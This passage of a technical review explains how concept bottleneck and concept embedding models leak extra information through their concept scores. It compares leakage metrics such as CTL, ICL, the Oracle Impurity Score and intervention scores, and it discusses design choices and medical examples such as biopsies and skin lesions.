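Measuring a model's accuracy on its concepts and final predictions cannot rule out leakage. Parisini and colleagues show this with three pairs of models. The models in each pair are almost equally accurate but behave very differently when a person replaces every predicted concept with its true value.

| Data | Concept scores and λ | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | S_int after correcting all concepts |
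|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy table | Probabilities, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.000 |
| Toy table | Log-odds, λ = 5 | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.301 |
| Flat shapes | Log-odds, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| Flat shapes | Log-odds, λ = 0.5 | 0.992 | 0.965 | 0.139 |
| Solid shapes | Probabilities, λ = 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Solid shapes | Probabilities, λ = 0.01 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.674 |

The last column is the intervention score, which compares two heads on the true concept values:

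S_int = (accuracy of a head trained on true concepts) − (accuracy of the model's own head)

On the toy table, a head trained on true concepts is right in every case, while the second model's own head is right in only about 70% of cases after correction, compared with 99% before. Because S_int compares the model's own head with a separately trained one, it does not count losses from a head that is too simple or from missing concepts.

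The two models in the toy pair differ in the type of score as well as in leakage. A log-odds of 1 is a probability of 73%, so the result for the second model may depend on which number represents "yes" in a correction. The other two pairs avoid this problem because the models in each pair use the same type of score.

Parisini and colleagues treat poor accuracy after correction as a sure sign of leakage, but warn that good accuracy does not rule leakage out. In the biopsy example, correcting every grade score to 0 or 1 lowers accuracy from 100% to 75%. No head can do better with the true grade, so S_int is zero, even though the original scores reveal every metastasis. Treating poor accuracy as a sure sign of leakage is probably too strong, because a head trained on scores between 0.2 and 0.8 might predict poorly from scores of 0 and 1 even without leakage.

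### Two scores based on mutual information

Parisini and colleagues also measure the information in the concept scores directly. Their concepts-task leakage (CTL) score for concept i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; Y)/H(Y) − I(cᵢ; Y)/H(Y))

The first fraction is the share of the uncertainty about the label that the predicted concept removes, and the second is the share that the true concept removes. Dividing by H(Y) keeps the score between 0 and 1. A negative difference means the encoder learned the concept poorly, so the formula sets it to zero.

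In the biopsy example, H(Y) is 0.811 bits and true grade carries 0.311 bits about therapy, or 38% of the total. The four leaking scores (0.05, 0.20, 0.80 and 0.95) determine the therapy decision for every patient, so they carry all 0.811 bits:

CTL = (0.811 − 0.311) / 0.811 ≈ 0.62

The subtler leak from the same example, with low-grade scores of 0.05 and 0.06, also has a CTL of 0.62, because mutual information depends on whether the scores separate the patients, not on how far apart the scores are. CTL therefore measures what a head could learn from a score, though a particular head may not be able to use all of it.

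The interconcept leakage (ICL) score makes a similar comparison for two concepts, i and j:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

In the earlier example of a model with concepts for grade and stage, 30% of patients with low-grade tumours and 60% of those with high-grade tumours have advanced disease. Suppose half of the tumours are high grade and the stage score has no leakage. The grade score is 0.05 for low-grade tumours at an early stage, 0.20 for low-grade tumours at an advanced stage, and 0.90 for all high-grade tumours. The normalised mutual information is 0.067 between the true concepts and 0.424 between the scores, so the ICL is 0.357.

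A model's overall CTL is the average over its concepts, and its overall ICL is the average over pairs of concepts. These averages can hide a serious leak in one concept. If one of 18 concepts has a CTL of 0.5 and the others have none, the model's CTL is only about 0.03. Parisini and colleagues found that leakage was often uneven. In the flat-shapes pair, the fourth concept leaked similarly in both models, while other concepts leaked much more in one model than in the other. They suggest using the separate scores to judge how risky it is to correct each concept, and a weighted average when some concepts matter more.

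They also give a rule for comparing models. Model A leaks more than model B if at least one of its two scores, CTL and ICL, is higher by a statistically clear margin and neither is clearly lower. If one is clearly higher and the other clearly lower, the comparison is inconclusive. The rule correctly identified the leakier model in all three pairs in the table.

*Measuring What Matters* reports a CTL of 0.098 and an ICL of 0.024 for a concept embedding model (CEM), which represents each concept by vectors instead of a single number. Both values are about twice those for the paper's standard CBM, but each model was trained only once, which is too few runs to establish a statistically clear difference.

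### Estimating information from a sample

The scores in these examples take only a few values, so their probabilities are easy to calculate. A trained encoder gives nearly every patient a different score, so probabilities can't be estimated by counting how often each value occurs. Parisini and colleagues instead use a nearest-neighbour method that Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger published in 2004.

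To see how the method works, imagine a plot of 1,000 patients with the grade score on one axis and the stage score on the other. For each patient, the method finds the distance to the third-nearest neighbour on the plot. It then counts how many patients lie within that distance on the grade axis alone, n₁, and on the stage axis alone, n₂. Leaving out corrections for small samples, the estimate is

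I ≈ average of log₂(3N / (n₁n₂))

Here N is the number of patients. If the scores are unrelated, both counts will be around 55, because 55/1,000 × 55/1,000 is about 3/1,000, and the estimate will be close to zero. If the scores are closely related, patients who are close on one axis tend to be close on the other, so the counts are smaller. If both counts are 20, the estimate is about 2.9 bits.

The estimate's bias depends on how many numbers describe each patient. As that count grows, points spread out, and even the nearest neighbours may be too far away to represent local conditions. In the CEMs that Parisini and colleagues trained, each concept vector had 16 numbers. To calculate a CTL from these vectors, they would have to subtract an estimate for a single number (the true concept) from an estimate for 16 numbers, and the two biases would not cancel.

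For CEMs, they therefore leave out the subtraction and report the average of I(ĉᵢ; Y)/H(Y), where ĉᵢ is now a vector. A developer can use this figure to compare two CEMs with vectors of the same length. It does not show how much of the information is leakage, because true concepts also carry information about the label. CTL and ICL can be calculated from a CEM's concept probabilities instead, but the CEM's head uses the vectors, so low values would be weak evidence about what affects the prediction.

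ICL is also harder to use with continuous scores, because the usual extension of entropy to continuous values can be zero or negative and changes with the scale of measurement. ICL is therefore guaranteed to lie between 0 and 1 only for scores with a finite set of values. CTL does not have this problem when the label is a class, because it divides only by the entropy of the label.

### Older impurity scores

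Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, avoided estimating mutual information. Their Oracle Impurity Score (OIS) uses small neural networks as helpers. One helper tries to predict the true value of concept j from the predicted value of concept i, and another tries to predict it from the true value of concept i. The OIS combines the differences between their AUCs over all k × k pairs:

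OIS = (2/k) · √(Σᵢ Σⱼ (AUC from ĉᵢ to cⱼ − AUC from cᵢ to cⱼ)²)

In the grade and stage example, true grade predicts stage with an AUC of 0.65, while the leaking grade score predicts it with an AUC of 0.88. The other differences are zero, so the OIS is 0.23. The formula does not include the label, so the OIS cannot measure concepts-task leakage directly.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested the score on 3,000 artificial cases with five correlated yes-or-no concepts. In a "pure" version, they represented each yes with a random number between 0.95 and 1 and each no with one between 0 and 0.05. In an "impure" version, they divided each range into 16 narrow slots and chose the slot according to the values of the other four concepts. A threshold of 0.5 still separated yes from no perfectly for every concept, but all five concepts could now be worked out from any one number.

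The OIS rose from 0.047 to 0.226. Three of four older measures of how well a model separates different properties did not change significantly, and the fourth changed by less than half a percentage point. One of the three that failed to detect the change uses mutual information, and the researchers suspect its estimate depends too heavily on technical settings. They take this as a reason to use the AUC of a helper network instead.

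The same test showed two weaknesses of the OIS. It was above zero for the pure scores because squaring the random differences in AUC prevents them from canceling out. It was also much too low for the impure scores. A helper that could read all the slots would have produced an OIS of about 0.75, so the small networks recovered only part of the leaked information.

Other experiments support the score. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared two models on the flat shapes, one using probabilities and one using log-odds. Correcting concepts raised the probability model's accuracy but lowered that of the log-odds model, which had a considerably higher OIS. To check that the method of correction was not responsible, they compared two log-odds models with heads of different sizes and found the same pattern. They also gave 75% of the images a background colour that matched the class. The resulting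 model still predicted concepts well on images without the colours but predicted the label poorly, and its OIS was higher. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (2024) also found that on most datasets, methods that scored better on a separate robustness measure had a lower OIS.

The OIS examines one predicted concept at a time, whereas the Niche Impurity Score (NIS) is meant to find information spread over several. For each concept, the NIS removes the predicted concepts that correlate with it above a chosen threshold, then measures how well a helper model can predict the concept from the rest. The score is the AUC of these predictions, averaged over all concepts and over thresholds from 0 to 1. A value near 0.5 is supposed to mean no impurity.

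Unlike the OIS, the NIS does not subtract how well the true concepts predict one another. If high-grade tumours tend to be at an advanced stage, even a clean stage score helps to predict grade and can raise the NIS. In the artificial test, the NIS was only slightly higher for impure scores (0.72) than for pure ones (0.66). Parisini and colleagues found high NIS values even for hard CBMs. In their three matched pairs, the NIS tended to be lower for the model that leaked more.

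### Validation against corrections

Parisini and colleagues trained models with probabilities and with log-odds at several values of λ, then measured how strongly each leakage score (CTL, ICL and the OIS) correlated with S_int. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise together exactly in proportion.

| Data | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy table, weakly related concepts | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
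| Toy table, strongly related concepts | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Flat shapes, unrelated concepts | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Flat shapes, related concepts | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Solid shapes, unrelated concepts | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Solid shapes, related concepts | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Birds | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Skin lesions (HAM10K) | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

The correlation for CTL was statistically significant in all eight settings, compared with five for ICL and three for the OIS. Parisini and colleagues conclude that both of their scores systematically outperform the OIS. The table supports this for CTL, but ICL's correlation was higher than the OIS's in five settings and slightly lower in three.

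All three scores did worst on HAM10K, the only medical dataset. CTL had a correlation of 0.49 with S_int (p = 0.018), so it explains about a quarter of the variation. ICL's correlation narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054), and the OIS had no detectable relation to S_int (p = 0.77). CTL is therefore a useful warning for a skin model, but it does not predict precisely how much a doctor's corrections would reduce accuracy.

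Some of the agreement probably comes from the choice of models. For the bird and skin lesion models, λ ranged from 0.001 to 10, and a low λ tends to increase both leakage and S_int. Any measure that falls as λ rises would correlate with S_int to some extent. Choosing between two models with similar settings is harder, and the three matched pairs are only a small test of that. S_int is also an imperfect standard because it can be zero even when a model leaks, as in the biopsy example.

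A second test used hard CBMs, which Parisini and colleagues treat as free of leakage by definition. CTL and ICL were not significantly different from zero for these models, but the OIS was above zero on every dataset and often as high as for models with substantial leakage. The OIS also varied widely between repeated calculations for the same model, because each calculation trains new helper networks.

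A model can still leak information after rounding. Suppose an encoder outputs a hard "yes" for every high-grade tumour and also, wrongly, for every low-grade tumour with metastases. Its grade value then matches the therapy decision for every patient, so its CTL is 0.62, the same as for the four soft scores. The developers would notice the problem from the concept accuracy of 75%. An accurate encoder makes few mistakes that could carry extra information, so its CTL should be near zero.

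### Comparing predictions with and without the scores

Makonnen and colleagues measure how much the predicted concepts add to a person's knowledge of the label once the true concepts are known:

I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C)

They train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from both the true and predicted concepts. Each classifier's average −log p, where p is the probability it gives to the correct label, estimates the corresponding entropy. In the biopsy example, true grade leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty about therapy and the leaking scores remove all of it, so the measure is 0.5 bits. Makonnen and colleagues suggest dividing this by I(Y; X | C), the most information the input could add about the label once the true concepts are known. If the image reveals every metastasis, the result is 1, meaning that all the information that could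 leak has leaked.

For a single concept, the measure is related to CTL by

I(Ĉ; Y) − I(C; Y) = I(Y; Ĉ | C) − I(Y; C | Ĉ)

The left side is CTL before normalisation. The last term is the relevant information that the true concept would add to the predicted one, and it is above zero when the encoder loses some of that information. Such losses offset leakage in CTL. In an extreme case, a score named "high grade" contains only metastasis status. Metastasis and grade are equally informative about therapy in this example, so CTL is zero, but Makonnen's measure is still 0.5 bits. Any developer would notice this error, because the score would be right about grade for only half of the patients, but a smaller error could hide a smaller leak in the same way.

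Makonnen and colleagues tested the measure on artificial data with controlled leakage. Each case had 500 or 2,500 random features, and the first b of them determined the true concepts, with some noise. They built the predicted concepts from all the features and made the label depend on both the true concepts and the leaked information. Increasing b left fewer other features to leak, so the measure should fall. They varied the number of cases (500, 2,000 or 10,000), the number of concepts (50 or 200) and the noise, and tested 30 levels of leakage in each setting.

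The estimates fell as expected in nearly all settings, but their reliability depended on the classifier. XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees that each correct earlier errors, gave the steadiest results. A neural network with one hidden layer worked fairly well when noise was low. A random forest, which averages many separate trees, often gave estimates that barely changed with the amount of leakage. It also frequently gave negative estimates. True mutual information is never negative, but an estimate can be if the classifier with more inputs makes worse predictions on new cases. To reduce errors in the probabilities, the team adjusted each classifier's confidence to match how often it was right.

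These experiments show that the measure usually moves in the right direction, but not that it gives the correct number of bits. In a preliminary test with real jointly trained CBMs on artificial data, the estimate fell as λ rose, as it should. Makonnen and colleagues did not test the measure on real images or patients.

### Missed leakage and false alarms

CTL and ICL can both be zero even when several concepts jointly carry extra information. Suppose a model has scores for "high grade" and "many dividing cells", and the grade score is shifted slightly up or down at random. The second score shifts in the same direction if the patient has metastases and in the opposite direction otherwise. Neither shift alone contains any information about metastasis. If half of the patients have metastases, the two shifts are also unrelated to each other, so the leak adds nothing to CTL or ICL. But a head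 that compares the shifts can identify every patient with metastases. Makonnen's measure can detect this leak if its classifier, which receives all the scores together, learns to compare the shifts. Ordinary training is unlikely to hide a leak this completely, although the cat-and-dog model of Havasi and colleagues also stores information in the difference between two scores.

Scores can also contain information that is unrelated to the label or the other concepts. Almudévar and colleagues count any information outside the concept set as leakage, so by their definition a grade score leaks if it reveals which scanner produced the slide. But CTL, ICL and Makonnen's measure will all be zero if scanners are unrelated to treatment and to the other concepts in the test data.

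These measures also do not show which part of an image a score came from. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) compares models that differ in how much they rely on regions outside the one where a concept appears. The OIS and NIS indicated no impurity in any of them, because both compare predicted concepts with true ones and do not test what happens when the image changes. CTL and ICL have the same limitation. A grade score based on the tissue around a tumour could pass all these tests if that tissue reliably matched the tumour's grade.

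Errors in the concept labels can have the opposite effect and make a clean model appear to leak. Suppose the pathologists in the biopsy example assigned the wrong grade to a random 10% of tumours, but the encoder learned to recognise the real grade perfectly. The recorded grade then carries 0.172 bits of information about therapy, and the encoder's score carries 0.311. The CTL is 0.17, even though the score contains only the real grade. Coarse labels can cause a similar false alarm, and the radiologists' whole-step grades for the knee X-rays may have done so.

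This is a practical concern in medical data. *Measuring What Matters* reviews the ten datasets that CBM developers use most, based on 123 papers. It classifies the concepts in all three skin datasets as subjective and reports annotation errors or uncertainty in one of them, SkinCon. Developers could have several specialists label the same test images, then calculate the leakage scores separately with each set of labels. If the CTL varied greatly between specialists, it would be weak evidence of leakage.

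Small datasets make every estimate less certain. CTL also has an upward bias in small samples, because setting negative differences to zero removes random errors in one direction and keeps those in the other. The HAM10K test set had about 650 images, but many cancer collections are much smaller. If a developer set aside a tenth of the 320 colorectal slides used for SI-MIL, the test set would have 32 slides, and a patient's three nearest neighbours would be almost a tenth of it. The OIS trains its helpers on 80% of the test set and tests them on the other 20%, which would leave six slides for calculating each AUC.

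## Design choices that increase leakage

Parisini and colleagues used their CTL and ICL scores to find out which design choices increase leakage. They trained each kind of model five times on different splits of the data and used their comparison rule to decide which kind leaked more. They used networks powerful enough to learn the concepts, so that weak encoders would not distort the results.

### Weak concept supervision

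Parisini and colleagues trained joint models on data with weakly and strongly related concepts, using low, intermediate and high values of λ, the weight on the concept loss. Leakage fell as λ rose but levelled off above zero. This fits the earlier evidence of leakage in sequential training, because joint training becomes more like sequential training as λ grows.

Raising λ further can reduce task accuracy and increase leakage. From about 10 upwards, training concentrates on the concepts and may neglect the task. On the toy table, task accuracy passed 90% in only three of the five training runs at each of λ = 10, 20 and 50. A head given accurate scores could get nearly every case right on this table, so the failures must come from the training procedure. On the solid shapes, leakage in models that use probabilities rose again at high λ, to well above its minimum. The best range of λ depends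 on the data and the type of score, and a developer can find it by calculating CTL and ICL at several settings.

### Scores richer than the labels

A pathologist's label for "high grade" has two values, while a probability can take any value between 0 and 1 and log-odds are unbounded. On every dataset, the lowest leakage that Parisini and colleagues could reach was higher in models using log-odds than in those using probabilities, and raising λ reduced leakage less in the log-odds models. When λ was low, both kinds of model leaked heavily and by similar amounts.

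The concept loss helps explain the difference. Suppose an encoder gives two patients with high-grade tumours probabilities of 0.999 and 0.99999. Their concept losses are 0.001 and 0.00001, so even at λ = 10 the total loss differs by only about 0.01. A head that receives probabilities gets two nearly identical numbers, but a head that receives log-odds gets 6.9 and 11.5. The encoder can use that gap to store a second finding, such as metastasis, with almost no increase in the loss.

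Log-odds are therefore a poor match for yes-or-no concepts, but Parisini and colleagues consider them reasonable for inherently continuous concepts, such as the size of nuclei.

### Missing concepts

Parisini and colleagues also trained encoders and heads together on the five reduced concept sets described earlier, using probabilities and three values of λ. In 14 of the 15 comparisons, the incomplete models leaked more than models that had every concept. The increase was significant at low and intermediate λ, and strong supervision generally did not prevent the extra leakage.

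The comparison has a weakness because each model's overall CTL is an average over its own concepts, which number 18 in the complete skin model and ten in the incomplete one. If the eight removed features leaked little, the average would rise even if the other ten leaked no more than before. This is unlikely to explain such a consistent result across five datasets, but comparing the same ten features in both models would be a cleaner test.

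### A head that cannot combine the concepts

In an earlier invented example, many immune cells indicate low risk in one type of tumour and high risk in another. A linear head cannot represent this rule if it receives the true concepts. An encoder can compensate by making each score depend on both findings:

| Tumour type | Immune cells | Score for "type B" | Score for "many immune cells" | Sum | Risk |
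|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Few | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 | High |
| A | Many | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | Low |
| B | Few | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.60 | Low |
| B | Many | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.90 | High |

Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, so concept accuracy is 100%. A linear head can add the two scores, predict high risk whenever the sum is above 0.75, and classify all four groups correctly. But among type A tumours, the tumour-type score now also reveals how many immune cells there are, which is interconcept leakage.

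Scores of 0.45 and 0.55 have a high concept loss, so a large λ discourages this pattern. Log-odds allow a similar pattern with a lower concept loss. Suppose the two scores are (−3, −3) in the first row, (−20, 3) in the second, (3, −20) in the third, and (3, 3) in the last. The encoder then gives every correct answer a probability of at least 95%, and the sums of −6, −17, −17 and 6 still separate high risk from low.

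Parisini and colleagues tested the effect by training models that pass concept probabilities to a linear head. They used three synthetic datasets, each with one rule that a linear head can represent and one that it supposedly cannot. The supposedly unrepresentable rule produced more leakage in seven of nine comparisons, and a high λ generally did not make up for it. However, three of the nine comparisons used the toy table, where a linear head can reproduce this rule as printed, which weakens the evidence. They did not test the effect on real data because a linear head is already nearly perfect on the bird and skin lesion datasets when it has all the true concepts.

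Training does not always find a pattern like the one in the table. In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) trained a soft CBM with a linear head on a similar rule, in which the label is 1 when exactly one of two concepts is present. At λ = 1, the model's accuracy was 51%, about the same as guessing.

Missing concepts and an overly simple head raise the same leakage scores, so a developer cannot tell from high scores alone which of the two to fix.

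### Two vectors for every concept

The main proposal of *Concept Embedding Models* was a design that gives each concept far more room. A CEM uses the image to compute two vectors, or lists of numbers, for each concept. One, ĉᵢ⁺, represents the concept as present, and the other, ĉᵢ⁻, represents it as absent. A small layer reads both and outputs the probability p̂ᵢ that the concept is present. The model then mixes the two vectors:

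ĉᵢ = p̂ᵢ ĉᵢ⁺ + (1 − p̂ᵢ) ĉᵢ⁻

The task head, which is usually linear, receives the mixed vectors of all the concepts. Each vector had 16 numbers in the image experiments, so for the 112 bird attributes, the user sees 112 probabilities but the head receives 1,792 numbers.

Suppose a CEM gives "high grade" a probability of 0.1, but a pathologist knows that the tumour is high grade. When she changes the probability to 1, the head receives the "present" vector instead of a mixture that is nine-tenths "absent". To prepare the model for such corrections, training replaces the predicted probability with the true value a quarter of the time, for each concept in each training case.

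Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues presented the CEM in 2022 as the first concept-based model that did not have to compromise between accuracy, interpretability and useful corrections. The accuracy results were strong:

| Task | Black box | Soft CBM | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one of two concepts | 99.3% | 51.4% | 99.2% |
| Whether two arrows point the same way, incomplete concepts | 97.6% | 48.2% | 97.1% |
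| Faces, 256 classes, six of eight attributes labelled | 26.8% | 25.1% | 30.6% |
| Birds, 200 species, all 112 attributes labelled | 73.4% | 73.0% | 77.1% |

The first row also gives reason to doubt the claim. A weighted sum of the two true concepts can be right for at most three of their four combinations, or 75% of cases. The CEM also has a linear head, so it can reach 99.2% only if the vector for one concept contains information about the other.

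To support the claim of interpretability, the paper introduced a concept alignment score, which measures whether test cases with similar vectors for a concept also share its true value. On the birds, the CEM scored 86.1 out of 100 and the soft CBM 80.8, but a black box trained without concept labels scored 82.1, more than the soft CBM. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that many attributes occur only in certain species, so a network that groups birds by species also groups them by attribute. By the same reasoning, a CEM can score well if its vector for "white wings" identifies the species, although that would be concepts-task leakage.

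### Information in the vectors

In the biopsy example, a CEM can leak without any sign of it in the probabilities. Suppose the same entry in both grade vectors is 1 when the image contains the trace of metastasis and 0 when it does not. Because the entry has the same value in both vectors, mixing them leaves it unchanged, whatever the probability of high grade. Two patients can both have a displayed 5% probability of high grade while the head receives a 1 for one and a 0 for the other. Correcting the grade does not change the entry either. The concept loss does not penalize this leakage because it applies only to the probability.

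The accuracy of CEMs hardly depends on how many concepts they have, which suggests that they work in this way. On the birds, a CEM was right 76.8% of the time with 28 of the 112 attributes and 77.1% with all of them. Parisini and colleagues point out that accuracy stayed almost the same even with 90% of the attributes removed. The true values of 22 attributes are enough to identify most of the birds, so this alone does not prove leakage. But the independent CBM that predicted 22 attributes from the photographs was right less than half the time, so the CEM probably gets much of its accuracy from other information in the image.

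Parisini and colleagues looked for that information directly in CEMs by measuring what share of the label's uncertainty each mixed vector removes. Across CEMs with different settings, task accuracy rose with this measure but was unrelated to concept accuracy. The measure omits the subtraction used in CTL, but the subtracted amount is fixed for any one dataset. Better concept prediction could also raise the measure without leakage, but then task accuracy should have risen with concept accuracy, and it did not.

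They also measured how well the vector for one concept predicts the true values of the others. In CBMs, a higher λ reduces interconcept leakage. In CEMs, a higher λ or more frequent corrections during training made the vectors more informative about both their own concept and the others. No combination of the two settings made vectors more informative about their own concept without also making them more informative about the others. Some of this increase may be legitimate where concepts are related, because a vector that represents grade more accurately also predicts stage better. This does not explain the increase in datasets whose concepts are unrelated.

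In the same models, CTL and ICL calculated from the probabilities fell as supervision increased, as they do in CBMs. A developer who checked only the probabilities could conclude that stronger supervision had solved the leakage problem, even though the vectors the head uses contained more information about other concepts.

### Alignment leakage

Parisini and colleagues describe another form of leakage, called alignment leakage, that can arise when a model receives corrections during training. They call the vector that matches a patient's true concept value "aligned" and the other "unaligned". If the tumour is low grade, the "absent" vector is aligned. A correction always gives the head the aligned vector, so training can reduce the task loss by making aligned vectors more informative about the label than unaligned ones.

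Suppose the model estimates a 60% probability of low grade for a patient whose tumour is low grade and has spread. The model has stored the trace of metastasis only in the "absent" vector, so the trace appears in the mixture at 60% of its full strength. When the pathologist sets the grade to low, the head receives the trace at full strength and recommends therapy more confidently. The correction improves the prediction by giving the head more information about metastasis, so the improvement is not evidence that the model uses grade as a doctor does.

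The encoder must predict from the image alone which vector will be aligned. If it confidently predicts that a low-grade tumour is high grade, it will probably put the extra information in the wrong vector. Alignment leakage should therefore help most when the model already favoured the right answer.

The alignment score compares how informative the two kinds of vector are:

A = [I(aligned ĉ⁺; Y) − I(unaligned ĉ⁺; Y) + I(aligned ĉ⁻; Y) − I(unaligned ĉ⁻; Y)] / H(Y)

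The result, averaged over concepts, lies between −2 and 2, and zero means no alignment leakage. The aligned ĉ⁺ and unaligned ĉ⁻ terms come from patients with the concept, and the other two terms come from patients without it. Each group therefore contributes one added term and one subtracted term, which largely cancels any difference between the groups in how predictable their labels are.

Parisini and colleagues found alignment leakage on two of five datasets, the toy tabular dataset and the bird dataset. It was stronger when λ was high and corrections during training were frequent, as they would expect from their explanation. They did not find it on the two shape datasets or the skin lesion dataset. The skin lesion dataset was the only medical one, so the study provides no evidence that alignment leakage affects diagnosis.

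They conclude that CEMs favour accuracy over interpretability and may be unsuitable for high-risk uses. Espinosa Zarlenga, who co-created the design, now acknowledges that CEMs leak but argues that the leakage can be acceptable if corrections still work.

### Side channels

Some models, such as hybrid CBMs, pass extra information to the head through unnamed values alongside the named concept scores. Espinosa Zarlenga counts this as leakage because the unnamed values can carry information about the label and any of the concepts.

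In the 2022 experiments, the hybrid model for birds had 112 named values and 1,680 unnamed ones. On the task with six of eight facial attributes, hybrid models were about as accurate as CEMs (30.2% compared with 30.6%), but correcting their named concepts had little effect on accuracy. The unnamed values can contain all the information in the named scores, so the head can make its prediction without those scores, and the concepts on the screen may have little to do with the result. Parisini and colleagues warn that such a model can become equivalent to a black box.

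A post-hoc CBM starts from a black box that someone has already trained. It calculates concept scores from the black box's embedding z, and a linear head combines them. When the named concepts cannot match the accuracy of the original model, *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) adds a residual, r(z), which is a second linear predictor that works on the whole embedding:

prediction score = w · c + b + r(z)

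Here c contains the concept scores, w their weights and b a constant. Training fixes the concept part before fitting the residual, so the residual cannot change the weights of the named concepts. A developer can also remove the residual to see how well the concepts perform alone. Both properties make the model easier to inspect than a hybrid CBM, where the head learns to use named and unnamed values at the same time. But the residual still uses the whole embedding, including any evidence about the named concepts.

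*Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) tested the residual on datasets where ordinary post-hoc CBMs responded poorly to corrections. The residual improved average performance slightly but had no significant effect on how quickly performance rose as more concepts were corrected. In the formula, the residual does not depend on the concept scores, so correcting a concept changes the prediction score by the same amount whether or not the residual is included, which may explain the lack of effect.

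*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) treats existing side-channel designs as special cases of one general model. It finds that interpretability depends jointly on how much the model relies on the side channel and how flexible its predictor is. The number of unnamed values in the side channel is therefore not enough to judge a design, since a model may make little use of a wide side channel or depend on a narrow one for most predictions.

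### Scores from image-language models

Models that score concepts by comparing images with phrases do not need expert labels. Parisini and colleagues did not measure leakage in these models, but they argue that it should occur as it does in other sequential CBMs, because the arrangement of images and phrases in the embedding space contains information beyond the named concepts.

A long list of phrases can preserve almost all the information in an image's embedding. If all embeddings have the same length, the similarity between an image and a phrase is a weighted sum of the numbers in the image's embedding. Suppose an embedding has 512 numbers and a developer scores it for 989 phrases, as many as in the vocabulary of Lazard and colleagues. Unless the phrases are too alike, the 989 scores determine all 512 numbers, just as two different weighted sums determine two unknowns. A linear head on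 the scores can then make any prediction that a linear classifier could make from the embedding.

This may partly explain why the descriptions Lazard and colleagues got from dense scores were hardly better than randomly chosen concepts. Their sparse method leaves less room for leakage because it keeps only about 25 terms, but it is designed to rebuild the embedding, which favours preserving information whether or not the terms describe it well.

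*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shows that accurate final predictions do not imply faithful concept scores, defined as scores with the smallest possible expected error against the true concepts. Calculating CTL also requires true concept values, which are unavailable without expert labels. Parisini and colleagues suggest testing such models on datasets that have labels, using the labelled concepts as the list of phrases.

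### Choices in slide and survival models

Parisini and colleagues tested skin images but not whole-slide images or survival data. The designs of the cancer models described earlier still show where leakage could occur.

| Model | Where the concept values come from | Main route for extra information |
|---|---|---|
| GleasonXAI | Probabilities learned from pathologists' outlines | The exact values of the probabilities |
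| SI-MIL | Formulas applied to nuclei | Unnamed embeddings that select the tiles |
| Sparse tile scores | An image-language model | Amounts chosen to rebuild the embedding |
| SCOPE with its residual | An image-language model | The residual, which works as a side channel |
| Cox model on predicted concepts | Scores inferred from images or genes | Soft scores and missing concepts |

GleasonXAI's design is the least conducive to leakage because its concepts nearly define the task and its head is a fixed sum with no learned weights. Its probabilities may still contain extra information, but the head cannot learn to treat a particular value as a sign of something else.

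SI-MIL calculates its concept values with fixed formulas, so training on the diagnosis cannot add a hidden signal to the measured size of a nucleus, but it can influence which tiles are measured. If the unnamed embeddings steer the model towards tiles where large nuclei coincide with an unrelated tissue pattern, the measurements are correct, but the choice of tiles carries information about that pattern.

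Models based on image-language scores combine several risks. They use continuous scores, usually have a linear head, and have no expert labels to tie each score to its intended concept.

Survival models often carry two leakage risks, an incomplete concept set and a Cox head that is too simple when findings interact. Giving the head log-odds instead of probabilities would add a third. In the earlier invented example, "fast-dividing tumour" had a weight of 0.7. If a leak raises a patient's probability for that concept from 0.05 to 0.20, her predicted hazard rises by 11%. If the head receives log-odds and has the same weight, the same leak roughly triples her predicted hazard. Even the 11% rise could reorder patients and so improve the C-index.

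Parisini and colleagues list later versions of CEMs for predicting the course of a disease and for diagnosing skin disease. They expect these models to have similar problems, though each would need its own evaluation. That evaluation would have to examine the vectors that reach the head as well as the probabilities shown to the doctor.

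## When correcting a concept improves or worsens the prediction

In the biopsy example, a patient whose low-grade tumour has spread gets a score of 0.20 for "high grade", and the head recommends therapy because the score is above 0.1. A pathologist checks the slide, sees a low-grade tumour and sets the score to 0. Her correction is right about the grade, but it erases the difference between 0.05 and 0.20, which was the only information about metastasis that reached the head. The score is now below 0.1, so the head no longer recommends the therapy the patient needs.

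Correcting every patient's grade raises the error rate from 0 to 25%, which is the intervention harm. The model could avoid this harm by accepting a new value only when its own score is on the wrong side of 0.5. It would then leave a score of 0.20 unchanged, since that already counts as "low grade". But a doctor who enters her findings at the start, as a hint to the model, overwrites correct scores as well as wrong ones.

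Corrections can also make predictions much more accurate. On the knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues found that replacing two of the ten predicted findings with their true values cut the typical error in severity from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model had the lowest error once all ten findings were correct, but did slightly worse than the others without corrections. Models with a linear head gained less from corrections than models with a more flexible head, although both kinds were about equally accurate beforehand. A model's accuracy without corrections therefore doesn't reliably show how much a doctor's input will help.

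### The case for benign leakage

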